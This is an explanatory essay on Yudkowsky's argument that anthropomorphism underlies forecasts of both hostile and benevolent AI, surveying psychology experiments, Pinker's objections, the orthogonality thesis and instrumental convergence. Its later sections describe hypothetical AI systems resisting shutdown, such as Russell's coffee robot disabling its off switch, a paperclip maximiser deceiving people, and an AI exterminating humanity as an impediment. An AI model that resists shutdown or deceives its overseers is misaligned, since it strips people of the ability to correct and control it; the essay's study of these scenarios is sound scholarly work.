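# Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that anthropomorphism lies behind predictions of both hostile and benevolent AI

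## What the 2008 chapter argues

Anthropomorphism is the expectation that something nonhuman will have humanlike properties, such as human motives or emotions. It is usually harmless when applied to pets, storms and cars, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, thinks it does harm when people try to forecast what a very capable AI would do. On the usual reading of his argument, people who expect such an AI to turn on its makers and people who expect it to look after them make the same mistake. They ask what they would want in the AI's place and assume the AI would want the same.

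Yudkowsky set out the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", chapter 15 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic edited the book, which Oxford University Press published on 3 July 2008. Its 25 contributors cover dangers from natural catastrophes to nuclear war. According to Seth Baum's 2009 review, the editors counted as global catastrophes only events that cause roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage.

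Yudkowsky circulated drafts of the chapter in 2006, two years before the book was published. A Korean translation on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he founded, carries the draft date 31 August 2006. He kept revising the text into 2007, the year he gives in print as the time of writing.

In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Friendly AI means an AI deliberately built with specified beneficial motives, and also the body of knowledge needed to build one. An optimization process is any system that steers outcomes into a small target region of a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up. Natural selection is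 also an optimization process, although it has no mind. The term is useful to Yudkowsky largely because it describes what a system brings about without assuming that the system has a humanlike mind.

### The argument in outline

Yudkowsky does not number his steps, and he spreads them over several sections of the chapter, but they come to this:

1. People predict other minds by consulting their own.
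2. They do so unawares, even while they sincerely believe that the thing in question is unlike a person.
3. What a system can do does not settle what it will try to do.
4. Possible minds differ from one another far more than human minds do.
5. So a forecast of what "AIs" will want, from someone who knows only that they are intelligent, has no support.

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason for the first step. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, each present independently in half the population. The chance that one organism has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Almost no organism has the complete adaptation, so selection can hardly favour it. In a sexually reproducing species, complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member has the parts. Yudkowsky counts the basic emotions as machinery of this kind, which is why anthropologists find joy, anger and disgust in every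 tribe. And since every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, imagining themselves in the other's place was an easy and mostly reliable way to predict what the other would do.

The premise requires only that people do guess this way, so it could hold even if this explanation is wrong. Experiments can test whether they do, and Yudkowsky cites one in which subjects told stories about God and about a fictional computer. In the August 2006 draft he also called the bias "insidious", a word he cut from the book.

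Yudkowsky mockingly calls the third step the giant cheesecake fallacy, which is inferring that an AI will do something from the fact that it could. He concedes that the step is a little anthropomorphic, because it treats "capability" and "motive" as separate parts that every mind must have. He still finds the distinction useful, but introduces the optimization process as a more general idea. The fourth step pictures mind design space, the set of all possible minds, with every human who has ever lived inside one tiny circle. He writes that the variety of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

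Yudkowsky concludes that predictions of hostile or benevolent AI are unsupported, though they could still be true. The space of possible minds presumably includes machines that hate people and machines that love them, and a forecaster could guess correctly by luck. To support his point, he uses a result from the theory of computation, which he credits to Rice (1953): no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand.

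The theorem proves less about AI than it may seem to. It rules out a method that works for every program, but a forecaster cares only about the programs somebody is likely to write. Yudkowsky more or less grants this when he says that he deliberately phrased the question to make it intractable. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "knows only that they are intelligent". As it stands, it does not apply to someone who knows how the makers of a particular AI trained it or what they were selecting for.

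### Robot armies and a cure for cancer

Yudkowsky uses Agent Smith, the program that hunts humans in the film *The Matrix* (1999), as an example of an anthropomorphized hostile AI. He points out that Smith is at first cool and blank. Later, while interrogating the human Morpheus, Smith vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows the universal human expression for that emotion.

Yudkowsky had explained the problem with this more fully in a 2006 journal article. He sees very little sense in an AI that has human emotions and suppresses them until stress breaks its composure, because emotions are intricate machinery that natural selection built into us. People overlook this machinery because they use it all day. The Norse found an angry god a simple explanation of lightning, although a brain capable of anger is vastly more complicated than Maxwell's equations. By this standard, Smith's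 calm is as suspect as his outburst, because it, too, is that of a human controlling his temper.

A benevolent prediction appears a little later, alongside another hostile one, in a short section on "aiming at the target" (15.5.2 in the book, 4.2 in the draft). Yudkowsky complains about storytellers who announce that AIs will attack humans with marching robot armies, or that AIs will invent a cure for cancer. He objects to both predictions because they are claims about AIs in general and leave out how the outcome depends on what people build. He uses the same logic against those who declare Friendly AI impossible, since that claim covers every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are kind.

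Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky returns to both hostile and benevolent AI and speculates about how each might act. A superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology but no Friendly motives would not need marching armies. A Friendly one might not set out to cure cancer, because the more basic problem is that nobody can program biological cells, and solving that would also get rid of cancer and diabetes. So a forecaster could be right about an AI's motives and still imagine it acting as a human general or philanthropist would.

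### The biologists' mistake

Yudkowsky takes an example from biology, where people had already made this error and been corrected. He writes that many biologists before the 1960s tried to predict evolution by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes". They expected natural selection to do what a decent person would do, and they found elaborate reasons why it would. He credits George Williams's 1966 work with beginning to correct this thinking. The chapter gives no example of the mistaken predictions, but he probably has in mind claims that Williams attacked, such as the claim that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group.

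Yudkowsky traces the mistake to the order of the biologist's reasoning, which began with a pleasant result and then looked for a way selection might produce it. Selection only keeps whatever genes happen to leave more copies, so there was no reason to expect it to produce that result. Yudkowsky fears that AI researchers will repeat the mistake by wanting a friendly machine and then thinking up reasons why any sufficiently intelligent machine would be friendly.

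The example is good evidence for the bias, because the biologists were trained scientists working in their own field on a process they knew to be mindless. It is a weaker guide to AI, because people have some choice over what they build, whereas nobody chose natural selection's target. It also shows the bias in only one direction, since the biologists wrongly expected kindness and Yudkowsky gives no matching example of scientists wrongly expecting malice.

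### How plainly he states the symmetry

Yudkowsky never explicitly says that anthropomorphism lies behind both hostile and benevolent forecasts of AI, although his summarizers put it more plainly. Readers have to infer the claim from his examples. He labels Agent Smith and the biologists as cases of anthropomorphism, but for the robot armies and the cancer cure, the fault he names is generalizing over all minds. The one point he calls "symmetrical" in the chapter is the tendency to underestimate how much AI could do for good or ill.

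Yudkowsky warns more strongly against predicting benevolent AI than against predicting hostile AI. He urges readers not to think up reasons why a generic optimization process would be friendly, and gives no equally pointed warning against thinking up reasons why it would be hostile. He considers a mistaken belief in an AI's friendliness an obvious path to catastrophe. Short accounts of the argument, such as encyclopedia entries, combine his remarks on both predictions into a single balanced claim, which represents the logic fairly but omits this difference in emphasis. He expects a powerful AI without Friendly motives to be fatal even though it "neither hates you, nor loves you", because it has other uses for your atoms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which he co-wrote, makes this point more sharply, discussing the idea of a robot rebellion under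 the heading "Indifference, Not Malice".

### Choosing one process

Yudkowsky argues that if nobody can say what AIs in general will want, people should stop asking and instead choose and build one particular powerful optimization process "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted".

Yudkowsky's model is the civil engineer. She needs to design only one bridge that she knows will hold a 30-ton vehicle, and doesn't need to be able to tell whether an arbitrary structure would. She can also leave a safety margin, since a bridge that holds more than 30 tons will do. Like the early biologists, she starts from a result she wants, but she then uses a rigorous theory to pick a design with that result, and builds it. Yudkowsky contrasts her with the alchemist, who knows why he wants gold but cannot explain why his reagents should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead.

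Wanting the right thing is therefore a small part of the work. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who train a neural network to recognize smiling human faces and make such smiles the goal of a more powerful AI. During development everything looks fine, since the AI can get its smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is superintelligent it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if the network files those under the same heading. (Bill Hibbard, whose proposal this was meant to criticize, read a draft and replied that the analogy behind it does not carry over to reinforcement learning in general.)

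Yudkowsky did not think the field was close to following this advice. He described neural networks as opaque, and the most powerful techniques of the day as basically incompatible with the requirements of Friendly AI.

### The 2001 version

Most of the 2008 argument was already in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work that Yudkowsky published through the Singularity Institute on 15 June 2001. In it, he calls anthropomorphism "the curse of futurists" and argues against it one motive at a time.

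Yudkowsky's first example is retaliation. A human who is punched in the nose punches back or makes an effort not to. A young AI that is punched might first think that it had better not stand there next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker meant to harm "the AI" rather than, say, its memory chips, that the two of them are now like opponents in a game of chess, and that attackers hit less often when they expect to be hit in return. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them the finished reflex. Yudkowsky argues that such complex adaptations do not appear in source code by themselves.

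Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that a clever AI would give itself an instinct to retaliate because retaliation is sometimes useful. He replies that the AI would judge usefulness by its existing goals, and could reason its way to retaliating when that served them. An instinct would save perhaps 1% of the time, perhaps 0.01%, and would make the AI retaliate even when its goals called for something else.

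Yudkowsky makes the same argument about selfishness and gives it more weight. Evolution selected among individuals, so every evolved creature has goals that centre on itself, but an AI need not have such goals. A young Friendly AI asked about its own welfare might reply, "The welfare of what?" Yudkowsky insists that this AI is unlike a human saint who has given up his own interests, because a self-centred goal system is something added to a mind, and here nobody added it. In a section headed "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", he applies this to the familiar story of AI rebellion. He agrees that keeping a selfish mind enslaved would be untenable, but argues that a mind without selfishness has no suppressed interests to rebel for.

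Even in 2001, Yudkowsky did not think that lacking human drives made an AI safe by default. A footnote describes a traffic-control AI that starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it has never occurred to it that this is bad. But the earlier work treats the absence of human drives mainly as good news, and Yudkowsky calls it one of the only reasons why Friendliness is possible at all. By 2008 he is using the same premise mostly to warn people against assuming that a machine will be nice.

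The earlier work also comes closer to saying outright that anthropomorphism lies behind predictions of both hostile and benevolent AI. In an interlude near the start, Yudkowsky says some people see AIs as enemies and worry about revolt, others see them as allies and worry about betrayal, and still others see them as comrades and wonder whether the affection will last. He traces all three kinds of story to the social instincts of the people who tell them.

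## Why people read human motives into machines

Yudkowsky's account of those social instincts starts with genetics. Using your own mind to guess at another works only if the two have much the same parts, and Yudkowsky uses the ten-gene calculation to argue that human minds do. If each gene is at 50% frequency, 1 in 1,024 organisms has all ten. Even at 90% frequency, only about 35% of organisms have all ten, and at 99% about 90% do.

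Such an adaptation can still evolve one part at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until almost the whole species carries it. A second gene that depends on the first becomes reliably useful only after that, and then it spreads too. Members of the species can still vary widely in degree. In Yudkowsky's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. By the same logic, people differ in how quickly they get angry, but almost everyone is capable of anger.

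An ancestor trying to predict a rival could use his own mind as a fair model of the rival's, and he had little alternative. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can simulate another person's neurons one by one, so the brain has to act the other person's part and see what follows. (Mechanomorphism is their word for the opposite error, expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical mindless machine.) The psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed something similar in 2007, calling knowledge of humans or of oneself the "readily accessible base for induction" about unknown agents. *Position* (2024), a critique of inflated claims about AI, quotes the passage.

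*Anthropomorphism in god concepts* (Westh, 2011) summarizes a different evolutionary explanation, from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie. Guthrie argues that mistaking a bear for a boulder can be fatal while the opposite mistake does little harm, so people err towards seeing living things, especially other people. This explains why people see agents where there are none, whereas Yudkowsky's argument explains what people assume about an agent once they recognize one, which matters more for forecasts about AI.

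There is now direct evidence that people predict a real AI this way. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had subjects make economic choices involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. The subjects then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In every problem the average prediction was much closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed the predictor's own choices. He and colleagues model a person's forecast as

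ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (the AI's actual departure from that average).

Someone who understood the AI perfectly would have ρ = 0 and r = 1, and the data rule out both values. Subjects projected their own choices onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people, but their predictions about other people were much more accurate. Experience with AI made no clear difference. These results are roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's account. However, the AI was choosing for a human, so humanlike choices were not an unreasonable guess, and subjects were not asked what the AI might want for itself.

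### The bug-eyed monster

Yudkowsky thinks people often attribute human motives to nonhuman minds without noticing. His example is the covers of old pulp science-fiction magazines, which occasionally showed a bug-eyed alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never reasoned that a giant insect would have a man's desires. He found the woman attractive and treated this as a property of hers, like her height, that any observer would notice.

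E. T. Jaynes, a theorist of Bayesian probability, called this the mind projection fallacy. People commit it when they mistake a fact about their own state of mind for a property of the thing they observe. Jaynes was concerned more with knowledge than with desire. For instance, when people call a phenomenon mysterious, they are describing their own ignorance of it.

In the 2008 chapter's version of the example, the artist never considers the alien's mind. In the later version, on the page If Anyone Builds It, he imagines himself in the alien's place but still finds the woman attractive. Reminding someone that the alien has a mind of its own would help with the first mistake but not the second. In either version, the covers illustrate the mistake but aren't much evidence of it, because an artist could have known that giant insects would ignore the woman and painted her to sell magazines.

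Yudkowsky imagines someone objecting that a giant male bug would more likely desire giant female bugs. The artist replies that the alien will soon notice how much nicer and softer human skin is, and will use its advanced technology to change its own tastes. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The artist no longer assumes that the alien already shares his taste, but he still assumes that it would want to acquire that taste. An alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to want to like soft skin, and a longer chain of reasoning only gives the artist more places to make the same assumption.

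The equivalent argument about AI grants that a machine may not start out kind, but claims that a clever one will see that kindness is better and rewrite itself. Whether this is the same fallacy depends on the claim that kindness is better. Some philosophers hold that moral reasons move any rational agent that understands them, and they would deny that the claim relies on a merely human taste. The charge of fallacy also fails if every step appeals to goals the alien already has. For example, if the alien wanted to trade with humans and liking soft skin helped it do so, a critic would have to answer the argument on its merits.

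### God and Uncomp

Yudkowsky relies on Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996) for evidence that people anthropomorphize without noticing, even against their stated beliefs. The two psychologists suspected that people asked directly about God recite their theology, so they tested memory for stories instead. They divided 52 students into groups of 22, 15 and 15. The first group heard eight short taped stories about God and, after each one, said whether certain statements had been in it. In one story, a boy trapped by a rock in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and "before long" God moves the rock. One of the test statements was that God finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy, which the story leaves open.

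Of the 66 statements, 44 concerned plain facts and 22 gave God a human limit. Students were right about 86.2% of the plain facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God, which is worse than guessing. Yet on a questionnaire, 94.4% agreed that God can do many mental things at once.

A second group heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer of the year 4093 whose sensors cover every square centimetre of the earth. All but one of the 15 students got full marks on a quiz about how Uncomp works. They then scored 49.1% on statements that gave Uncomp human limits, compared with 81.5% on plain facts. Yudkowsky calls this the key result, because people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human.

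The experiment supports less than that. A score of 49.1% is close to chance, so the students may have been confused about Uncomp rather than imagining it as a person. Barrett and Keil thought the concept was probably too new and complicated for most of them to apply. The errors concerned Uncomp's location and how much it could attend to at once, not its motives. The experiment was also poorly suited to studying motives, because the description had already given Uncomp a mission to do good and programs for ethics and emotions.

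A follow-up gave 81 students printed stories and unlimited time. They still made many errors about God, scoring 62.2% after an adjustment for how well each did on plain facts. But a group reading about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings whose written descriptions they could consult, scored 92.5%. This suggests that a forecaster with enough time and a specification to consult can mostly avoid the error. In a third study, 13 students retold four of the stories in their own words, and half of the 52 retellings added human limits, such as God being unable to hear birds over a loud jet.

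Westh argues that the stories themselves gave students the idea. The key sentence in the river story says that "though" God was answering another prayer, before long he responded. "Though" makes sense only if answering the first prayer would normally delay the second, so a student who concludes that God takes prayers in turn is reading the story well. The descriptions of Mog and his companions were a strong cue in the other direction. Westh also points out that some of the supposedly human limits, such as being in one place, apply to rocks too. He proposes rerunning the experiment without the cue words, though he expects some of the effect to remain.

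Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied God*, used short statements instead of stories. They asked Christians to judge quickly whether each statement was true or false according to their theology. Some statements, such as "God has beliefs that are false", fit our intuitions about persons but contradict the theology. The 127 participants in the first experiment were slower and less accurate on these than on statements where intuition and theology agree. In a pre-registered repeat with only 19 students, accuracy on statements about God's mind was 96.5% when intuition and theology agreed and 87.9% when they conflicted. The pattern did not appear when Barlev and colleagues replaced "God" with "my priest", so awkward phrasing is an unlikely explanation.

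The basic finding stands, but the effect is probably smaller than the 1996 figures suggest. A gap of about nine percentage points is much smaller than one of 47, and although the methods differ too much for a strict comparison, one would expect a smaller gap if Westh is partly right. Training may also weaken the tendency. For *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning* (2016), Chilcott gave a story task to 184 devotees of Krishna in West Bengal. He expected devotion to a personal god to increase the error, but the more observant devotees made it slightly less often, perhaps because their tradition teaches beginners about Krishna's nonhuman side. All of this later work is about gods, however, and the evidence on computers still comes only from the 15 students tested with Uncomp.

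### Smarter, therefore kinder

When researchers ask directly, people don't attribute much of a mind to AIs. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compared 26 AI and non-AI entities and found that people see low to moderate mental agency in AIs. However, people do seem to expect a clever AI to have good motives.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine pre-registered studies with about 3,900 participants, mostly British. In a typical study, participants read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence, then rated how moral they expected him or it to be. In one study of 695 people, about half read about the agent's intelligence and the rest about its morality. Those who read about intelligence gave the more intelligent agent higher morality ratings. The description accounted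 for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors in the design (partial eta squared = 0.11).

Calling an AI "moral" might mean only that it knows the rules, which a cleverer machine plausibly would know better. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to be fair. They told participants to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has. Among 353 people, the effect was 0.50 on competence and 0.16 on motivation. Another 362 people rated an agent before and after a breakthrough that made it vastly more intelligent. Expected moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. A final 365 people, asked directly what such a change would do, expected similar increases in moral motivation for both (d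 = 0.92 for the AI, 0.89 for Tom).

These participants were in effect rejecting the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. It is less clear that they did so by projecting human traits onto machines. If people were only applying a belief about humans to machines, the effect should be no larger for machines, but in two of the studies it was larger. Myers and Everett mention anthropomorphism as a possible explanation and acknowledge this problem. Participants may instead have trusted the developers to build something ethical. They also knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except that experts rated it highly or poorly, and it isn't strange to guess that a machine that is good in one respect is good in others.

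### Expecting malice

There is less evidence that people project hostility. Myers and Everett also asked how dangerous the agent would be, and the results were mixed. Greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in the last study (d = 0.46), slightly less dangerous in another (d = −0.17), and no different in two more. Danger ratings also don't measure perceived malice, since a person can fear a powerful machine without thinking it bears a grudge. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) has the same limitation, because it measured how threatened people felt by AI. Myers and Everett suspect that people find it less natural to imagine a cruel AI than a cruel human, which would mean that most people don't picture an AI like Agent Smith by default.

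*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people attribute ill will to AI. Participants read about a user who gave an AI a harmless goal. The AI chose harmful means to reach it and lost people money. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, and 26% of their explanations referred to intent or foreseeability. But the story had already supplied the harmful choice, so the experiment shows how people explain a bad act by an AI and doesn't show whether they would have expected one. For now, the evidence that projection produces hostile forecasts comes mostly from films and magazine covers.

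### What a biased origin does to a forecast

If projection is behind many forecasts of both hostile and benevolent AI, that is a reason to ignore those forecasts, but not to believe the opposite. If a forecaster would predict a kind AI whatever sort of AI was coming, then by Bayes' rule hearing that prediction should not change your odds. Someone who put the odds at three to one against a kind AI should still put them at three to one against after hearing it.

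Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to wipe out humanity, but on the If Anyone Builds It website they reject the argument that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid work, because it assumes AIs have humanlike emotions. Discussing a different bad argument for the same conclusion, they write that an argument can be invalid even if its conclusion is correct.

Myers and Everett provide a current example on the optimistic side. They cite evidence that more capable AI models today tend to match human moral judgments better, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who assumes that smart machines are good machines is therefore roughly right about these systems, "but for the wrong reasons", and would misjudge a capable model whose makers had skipped the training.

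Yudkowsky writes that if someone's first mental image of an AI came from asking what they would do in its place, then anthropomorphism caused their belief, and no later rationalization changes that. He is right about the cause, but the later reasoning may still be sound. Someone who got the idea of a machine revolt from a film may afterwards find a sound argument for it, and so may someone who expects AI to be benevolent. Yudkowsky's point removes only the support that either of them got from imagining themselves in the machine's place.

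## Whether an AI could be dangerous without human drives

A forecaster who avoids anthropomorphism must still explain why an AI would do what it could do. In an absurd example from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument obviously fails because the superintelligence would also need a motive to bake them.

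Yudkowsky thinks people sometimes conclude that an AI would do something merely because it could. One person says that nobody should build a powerful enough AI because it could wipe out humanity. Another says that somebody should build one because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both leave out the premise that the AI would decide to do so. The prediction that people will have nothing left to do because AI can do every job better also depends on the unstated premise that the AI would take the jobs. Someone who argues for the missing premise has not committed this fallacy, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree largely about whether he has a good argument that a powerful enough AI would decide to wipe out humanity.

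Yudkowsky's diagnosis treats capability and motive as separate parts of a mind, so that one could change the motive and keep the capability. People are a bit like that, since a surgeon keeps her skill when she stops wanting to operate. A classic chess program also has this division, since the programmer can change what counts as winning without changing the search procedure, but natural selection does not. Yudkowsky admits that the division is a little anthropomorphic. This admission matters more than he suggests, because his best-known critic and the orthogonality thesis both rely on the division.

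### Pinker's case

That critic is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, who uses the distinction against people who fear AI. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competition that left some of us with a desire for conquest. Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover treat this primate trait as part of intelligence itself, and so project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He finds it telling that few people who predict a takeover imagine an AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but uninterested in dominating anyone.

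Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* compares the fear that intelligent machines will want to dominate us to a fear that jets will seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. It argues that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Popular Science adapted the passage in 2018 as *We're told to fear robots*.

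Pinker has a separate answer to the newer worry that a machine might do harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it. His examples include an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and Yudkowsky's own example of one that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be stupid enough to give it control without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand an instruction. Pinker thinks intelligence consists of balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means. In an interview reposted by a forum user, C C, as *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*, he says that a machine pursuing one goal and oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid".

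In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the designs. He sees no reason why the same society would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. In an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that no goal is intelligent or unintelligent in itself, so somebody has to build the goals in from outside.

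Others have made similar arguments. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, borrowed Pinker's 2015 passage and added that no programmer would bother to build competitiveness or vengeance into an AI. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), accused believers in superintelligence of taking a trait they know from being human, attributing it to computers and imagining a "super" version of it.

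In September 2026 Pinker turned down a public debate with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously. In his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stands by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In late November, on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), he and Shermer discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

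Pinker and Yudkowsky agree almost completely on that question. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a mind without selfishness has nothing to rebel for, and his complaint about Agent Smith is similar to the argument in Pinker's 2015 essay. But Pinker concludes that an AI without a built-in wish to dominate is a safety problem like any other machine, while Yudkowsky thinks it could kill everyone without that wish. Pinker's latest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), happens to illustrate the difference. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels and then exterminates humanity. The passage mentions no grudge or lust for power, and says the AI kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment".

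### Fetching the coffee

Two claims support the idea that an AI could be dangerous without human drives. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012 and which is close to Pinker's remark that goals are extraneous to intelligence. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI with the goal of curing malaria and one with the goal of counting grains of sand would both do better if they had more computers and nobody could switch them off.

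Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability p that somebody switches it off on the way, and it can disable its off switch beforehand at a cost c. Its expected scores are

leaving the switch alone: 1 − p

disabling the switch: 1 − c

so it disables the switch whenever p is greater than c. If the chance of a shutdown is 1% and disabling the switch costs nothing, the scores are 0.99 and 1. The robot doesn't fear death, but, as Russell likes to point out, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In a 2019 argument with LeCun on Facebook, he made the example nastier by giving the robot a button that switches off the human, and the arithmetic comes out the same way.

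This is the reasoning behind the 2008 chapter's line about an AI that neither hates nor loves you. In an interview that Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky now also compares people to ants under a skyscraper whose builders have nothing against them. Yudkowsky uses both remarks to answer the charge of projecting human malice onto a machine, but they don't show that a given AI would want to build anything so large.

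LeCun replied that Russell's robot belongs in a fantasy world, where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them such objectives without safeguards. Safeguards do change the robot's behavior. With a penalty h for touching the off switch, it leaves the switch alone unless p is greater than c + h. But the penalty covers only the switch, so a robot that locks the kitchen door behind it incurs no penalty unless its designers anticipated that. Pinker would presumably say that they will discover the problem in testing. Food processors became safe in roughly this way, and his accident figures are impressive, but engineers could learn from those accidents because they were small enough for plenty of engineers to survive.

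Russell's remedy is to leave the robot unsure of what people want. He and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked this out with colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to the coffee being worth 1 to its owner and a 10% chance to it being worth −5, because the owner may have a heart condition. If the robot disables its off switch and fetches the coffee, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If it leaves the switch to an owner who knows the answer and will stop it only in the bad case, the expected value is 0.9. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, though that reason weakens as it becomes surer of what the owner wants. So whether a coffee-fetching robot resists shutdown depends on its goal and on how certain it is about that goal.

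### Knowing and caring

Pinker's other objection was that a machine brilliant enough to be dangerous would surely know what we meant. Yudkowsky's side mostly agrees. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summed up the reply in the title of a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Understanding an instruction doesn't give a machine the goal of carrying it out as intended. Writing about Pinker's 2015 essay on the institute's blog, Bensinger likewise argued that an AI can do harm without any human motive.

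Humans are the usual example of the gap between knowing what a design process favored and wanting it. Biologists know that natural selection shaped sexual desire because it led to offspring, yet they still use contraception. Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces is meant to work the same way. By the time the AI is clever enough to understand what its programmers intended, the network's loose category of smiles is already its goal. In Yudkowsky's story the programmers made the mistake by giving the AI the wrong goal, whereas Pinker treats it as an elementary blunder by a brilliant machine.

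Pinker's two arguments are also in tension. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, a very intelligent machine could lack the goal of respecting what people intended. He can avoid the conflict if he means only that builders will give their machine the goal of doing what they ask, and that it will be clever enough to work out what that is. But then his argument depends on whether builders can put a chosen goal into a machine, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can. He says in a podcast discussion, whose transcript Aaronson posted, that current AIs are "grown more than built" and end up as huge arrays of numbers that nobody can decode.

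Aaronson is less sure than Yudkowsky that a machine could understand human morality and remain unmoved by it. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he points out that the paperclip maximiser is supposed to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use it to question its goal of making paperclips. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. His doubt requires only that learning sometimes changes a mind's goals, as it does in people, so it need not repeat the pulp artist's assumption that aliens would share human tastes. The orthogonality thesis can't settle how often such a change would happen in a machine, because it is only about what is possible in principle.

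### How far convergence goes

Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, but that doesn't show that an AI would pursue resources as far as Yudkowsky fears. In an email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker said that only a clueless engineer would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximizing its power. This misses the argument, because a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it that goal.

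The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a better objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asks what a perfectly rational agent would be likely to choose if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open later. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including gathering resources and self-improvement, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support for predicting catastrophe.

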